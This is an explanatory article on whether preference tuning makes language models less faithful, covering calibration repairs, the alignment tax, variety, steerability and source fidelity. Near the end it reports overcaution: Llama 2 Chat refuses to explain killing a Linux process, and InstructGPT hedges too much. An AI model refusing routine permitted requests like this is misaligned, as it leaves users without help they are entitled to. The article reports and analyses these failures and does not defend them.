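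Spectrum Tuning makes a base model much easier to use but seldom improves its ability to learn from examples. The tuned model was the best calibrated of the three versions in only 9 of 15 comparisons. On one dataset of people's opinions, the tuned Gemma was worse calibrated than its base model, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.116 against 0.069.

The trade-off is a loss of ordinary helpfulness. On general benchmarks, the new models did about as well as their base models and worse than the usual tuned models. They often did not follow precise requests such as "In five words". On a set of chat prompts with many such requests, they produced no more usable variety than a base model with a few examples in its prompt.

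In a smaller experiment, Sorensen and colleagues started from the tuned models instead of the base models. The resulting models matched target distributions just as well, and their log loss on multiple-choice tasks was only 8% higher, whereas the ordinary tuned models' log loss had been more than two and a half times as high. The loss of fidelity in existing chat models therefore appears to be largely reversible, though the experiment measured only fidelity, not whether the models were still good assistants.

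### What a lower calibration error leaves unrepaired

The repairs act on different things, and most of them touch only a model's confidence:

| Repair | What it needs | What it improves | Does the model's output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | Labeled questions like the ones in use | Token probabilities | No |
| Per-token temperature | Instruction data and one extra layer | Token probabilities | No |
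| BaseCal | The base model, or part of it | Confidence in a finished answer | No |
| DiCal | The base model and unlabeled questions | Multiple-choice probabilities | No |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Labeled questions | Multiple-choice probabilities | Yes |
| CALM | Training data and held-out questions | Token probabilities and agreement among samples | Yes |
| Reward calibration | Preference pairs or a changed reward | Stated confidence | Yes |
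| Proper-score reward | Observed outcomes or votes | Stated probabilities | Yes |
| Spectrum Tuning | Many samples from each of many sources | Fit to distributions, variety | Yes |

BaseCal gives a system a better estimate of how likely its factual answers are to be right. The system still writes poems as repetitive as before and picks "7" when asked for a random digit.

A developer could also generate text at the calibrating temperature. This would add variety, but it can fill long answers with nonsense and would make rule-breaking more likely. Suppose a chess model gives 2% of its probability to one illegal move and the rest to legal moves, with nearly all of that on a single move. At a temperature of 2.5, the illegal move's share rises to about 17%.

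The main experiments in these papers don't test board games or measure perplexity on ordinary documents. The closest evidence on text prediction comes from Spectrum Tuning, which tested how well models predict prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Gemma's average loss per prompt was 69 nats for the base model, 117 after the usual tuning and 70 after Spectrum Tuning. The dependable way to get legal moves is to have a program remove the illegal ones before the model chooses, as Dynomight did with the open models. This requires no retraining.

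## Must a more helpful model be a less faithful one?

A more helpful model probably doesn't have to be less faithful in most of the ways that matter to users. Today's tuning clearly has drawbacks, such as worse prediction of ordinary text, but the evidence is mixed on whether they grow as a model becomes more helpful. No training method could avoid them when one prompt has to serve two purposes. The argument that they are unavoidable is much less convincing when the prompt can specify which purpose the user has in mind.

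### The case for a necessary conflict

Li and colleagues, who found the repeated anchor spans in Llama 2's answers, argue that a model with fixed capacity must give up some ability to predict text to gain the ability to act. An answer that opens with "There are three reasons" works only if three reasons follow, so a model that writes long answers needs its later text to be fairly predictable.

Most prompts leave a great deal open, and a base model samples from everything people might have written next. Any mistakes it makes then become part of the text it continues. If each token has a 0.1% chance of sending the text off course, and the text never recovers, about 63% of 1,000-token answers will go wrong.

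Li and colleagues also make the point in terms of reinforcement learning. An agent that can choose its next state *s'* does at least as well as one that lands there by chance, because an average reward is never higher than the best one:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s')\,R(s')\;\le\;\max_{s'} R(s')$$

If three continuations are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, choosing the best earns 1 and drawing at random earns 0.5 on average. An agent therefore gains by making its own future less random. Li and colleagues expect models to keep returning to passages that have earned high rewards, even under very different training methods. A predictor, by contrast, has to preserve the real uncertainty of human-written text.

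### Where the argument stops

Helpfulness and faithfulness conflict within a single output distribution. If people answer a prompt with "coffee" 60% of the time, a model can't match that figure and also recommend coffee every time. But a language model's output distribution depends on the prompt, so it could predict a survey respondent's answer after one prompt and recommend a drink after another.

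Li and colleagues point out that prompts almost never fully specify what the user wants, which explains why prompting a base model to act as an assistant often fails. This is a weaker objection to training a model to switch between predicting and acting, since a short marker could signal which one is wanted. They themselves suggest a system that decides when to call a predictor and when to call an agent.

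The condition of fixed capacity also matters because the two behaviors might compete for the same parameters. Some evidence suggests that the competition is mild. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copied internal activations from a preference-tuned Llama 3.2 1B into its base model and found that a few directions in the middle layers reproduced most of the effect of tuning. This result comes from only one very small model, but such a compact change should leave room for both behaviors.

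The argument also runs together coherence and repetition. A model needs to be able to predict the rest of an answer once it has begun, but it doesn't need to begin every answer the same way. It could choose an outline at random and then stick to it. If the outline is recognizable from the answer, the total uncertainty, or entropy *H*, splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{answer})=H(\text{outline})+H(\text{answer}\mid\text{outline})$$

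Only the last term has to be low for the text to be coherent. Eight equally likely outlines would still provide three bits of variety. Reward favors a single outline only if it scores better than the others. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is random.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the abilities a model loses through tuning the "alignment tax". The classic example is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues gave the 175-billion-parameter models several worked examples per prompt and got these scores, where higher is better:

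| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing pretraining text into RLHF recovered most of the lost performance, and the contractors' preferences hardly changed. But on DROP without worked examples, the model trained this way still scored only 15.2, compared with GPT-3's 27.5.

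Strengthening the KL penalty was not an adequate substitute for including pretraining text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a penalty 100 times the default didn't remove the losses, and it greatly reduced reward. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the model's answers to RLHF prompts, while the pretraining text directly exercises the abilities at risk.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* that as their 3-billion-parameter model's reward rose during training, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Its performance on common-sense tasks improved at first and then declined.

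Researchers compared several ways to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of pretrained abilities during RLHF. These included stopping early, penalizing changes to the parameters and training only a small number of added ones. All reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging each parameter's values from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise. On two of three benchmarks, this worked better than replaying pretraining text, even when the replay used four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data.

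A refined version uses different averaging weights for different groups of layers. On Zephyr 7B, a DPO model, it raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Gains this small could be partly noise. If they are real, Zephyr still had room to improve its win rate and its other scores together. Lin and colleagues did not eliminate the tax, however.

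### Generalization against variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The RLHF versions did better on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For example, the RLHF version trained to summarize Reddit posts also summarized news articles better than its SFT counterpart.

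However, RLHF greatly reduced how much 16 summaries of the same post differed in wording and meaning. Raising the KL penalty made the summaries worse and reduced their variety further.

The evidence for a trade-off between generalization and variety is weaker than it first appears. RLHF generalized clearly better than SFT only on the hardest instruction-following test. The loss of variety appeared in summarization, where both methods lost about the same amount of quality on unfamiliar inputs. Early tests on instruction-following found no meaningful difference in variety between the two methods, though the measures may not suit long answers.

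Kirk and colleagues also drew 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. These summaries beat the RLHF model's, and across different posts they were about as varied as ordinary SFT summaries. Selecting answers by reward therefore doesn't have to give every answer the same style, although it needs 16 times as many samples. They suspect that some trade-off is unavoidable but that current methods could still improve it.

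Later studies, mostly of training on checkable tasks, have complicated both sides of the comparison. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that SFT could match or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making benchmarks if the training data included varied prompts and worked reasoning, so good generalization may not require reinforcement learning. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that both methods reduced the variety of answers to mathematics problems, but reinforcement learning reduced it much more and left more problems unsolved after repeated attempts.

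### Do the costs keep pace with the benefits?

If variety were the price of accuracy, each further loss of variety should buy some accuracy. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports a case where it bought very little. The table compares three lengths of SFT on a set of mathematics problems, with entropy as a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were:

| Amount of SFT | Entropy | Solved in one try | Solved in several tries |
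|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Too much | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

Training at first improved the model's success rate both on the first try and over several tries. With further training, the model lost 87% of its remaining entropy, and its first-try success rate rose by 0.6 percentage points while its success rate over several tries fell. The experiment did not involve preference tuning, so it is evidence about the narrowing of a model's outputs in general.

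The side effects of tuning also depend on the method. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) trained Qwen models to give less weight to power as a value and tracked how their other values changed. The relationship between the intended change and the side effects differed between SFT and DPO. That result is hard to reconcile with a fixed tradeoff between helpfulness and fidelity. West and Potts found a correlation between benchmark scores and predictable play, but in too few models to establish such a tradeoff.

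Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, found large differences between tasks within a single model. Yuan trained Qwen3.5 4B with DPO, plus a term that kept the preferred answers likely, and repeated the training eight times. The three tests used synthetic requests and passages about company filings:

| Task | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Copy three facts from a passage into a fixed format | −0.55 |
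| Write a correctly formatted request to a software tool | −3.52 |
| Reply with one of five category labels | −30 |

Most of the preference pairs favored analytical answers of around 200 words, so a one-label reply was very unlike what training rewarded. This mismatch could plausibly explain the 30-point loss, but Yuan didn't test it directly. Most of the loss occurred over a limited stretch of training instead of building up steadily as the model separated preferred answers from rejected ones.

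The scoring method also made a big difference. Partway through training, accuracy on the copying task was 62% under exact matching but 99% when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer. Some apparent losses in accuracy may therefore be changes in answer format.

### Staying faithful to a source

Helpfulness and fidelity can improve together when people want both. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summaries, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. Contractors who compare summaries have an obvious reason to prefer the accurate one, so rewarding what they prefer also rewards fidelity here.

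InstructGPT is an old model, and a drop to 21% still leaves many invented facts. Yuan's copying task is a more recent but much narrower check. Accuracy on that task stayed within the study's preset margin of five points, which is consistent with the view that preference tuning can leave a model as faithful to its source as before.

### Taking an assigned point of view

It is harder to keep a model faithful to an assigned role or opinion, because training may reward only one side. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one favoring the individual and one favoring the group. They trained models to favor one side, then asked them to answer from each side's point of view. A model succeeded on a question only if it followed both instructions.

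The models started out highly steerable, but after enough one-sided training they often chose the trained side's answer regardless of which side the prompt specified. The researchers saw this with SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and with RLHF on Llama 3.1. It also happened on topics left out of training. More training steps made it worse, as did a weaker KL penalty in the RLHF and DPO runs. Steerability declined later when models answered in their own words.

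This is good evidence that the loss of faithfulness can grow with training pressure. However, the pressure was artificially one-sided, and ignoring a requested point of view hardly makes a model more helpful.

In most of the failures, the model could not recognize which answer expressed the opposing view. Only a small share were refusals to give an answer the model had recognized. Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained the final Llama models to match answers to views. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default.

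The recognition questions resembled the steering prompts, which may have inflated the recovery. Even so, a model with a single set of weights had a strong default and could depart from it on request. Doing this is much easier than predicting the full range of human text, but this kind of switching is missing from an argument about a single output distribution.

### The price on a single prompt

Sometimes the prompt doesn't settle which view the user wants, and a developer may want the model to express several views in set proportions. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for missing those proportions to the RLHF objective. With *β* again as the price of moving away from the reference model, the objective is

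$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}[p_\pi\,\|\,q]$$

Here *p_π* is the share of the model's answers that express each view, *q* is the target and *λ* is the strength of the new penalty. The best model gives view *s* a share of

$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\,q(s)^{a},\qquad a=\frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}$$

where *p_RLHF* is the share under ordinary RLHF. Among answers that express the same view, the model's relative preferences don't change.

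If ordinary RLHF would produce a 99/1 split and the target is 50/50, setting *λ* equal to *β* gives a split of about 91/9. A very large *λ* brings the split close to 50/50. When *β* is 0.1, an exact 50/50 split lowers the ordinary RLHF objective by 0.16 points.

Some loss is unavoidable, because a constraint can never raise the maximum reward. But the developer can choose how large the loss is and limit it to prompts that call for several views. The practical evidence is still thin. In two preliminary tests on a Llama 3 8B model, a version of this method moved answers on one value towards what the reward favours and answers on another towards their target mix.

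### Costs that help nobody

Some side effects of tuning make a model worse for everyone. Lambert and Calandra cite Llama 2 Chat, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. They blame such failures on a mismatch between what the reward model measures and what users need. If they are right, better rewards could make models more helpful and also remove some of the side effects. But their position paper doesn't test how much of the damage a better reward would remove.

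Preference tuning can evidently raise or lower a model's expressed confidence, depending on what raters reward. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged too much partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. Other reward models penalize hedging. Overconfidence is therefore not an inevitable result of training a model to please people.

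### When one good answer is better

Many users want a good answer, not a faithful sample of what people might write. Tuning often gives them one when prompting alone doesn't. Contractors preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time over GPT-3 with a prompt that included examples to help it follow instructions.

Sampling can also make a well-calibrated model less accurate. If the model gives one answer a 70% chance of being right and the only alternative 30%, it will be right 70% of the time if it always chooses the likelier answer, but only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if it samples from those probabilities. Someone who asks only once is therefore better served by output narrowed to the likelier answer.

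A model that always gives its best answer can still express calibrated confidence, because adding that the answer has a 70% chance of being right does not make it less accurate. But always giving the best answer rules out variety on the same prompt, so a user who wants ten different stories, or a realistic range of survey responses, has to be able to get them by asking.
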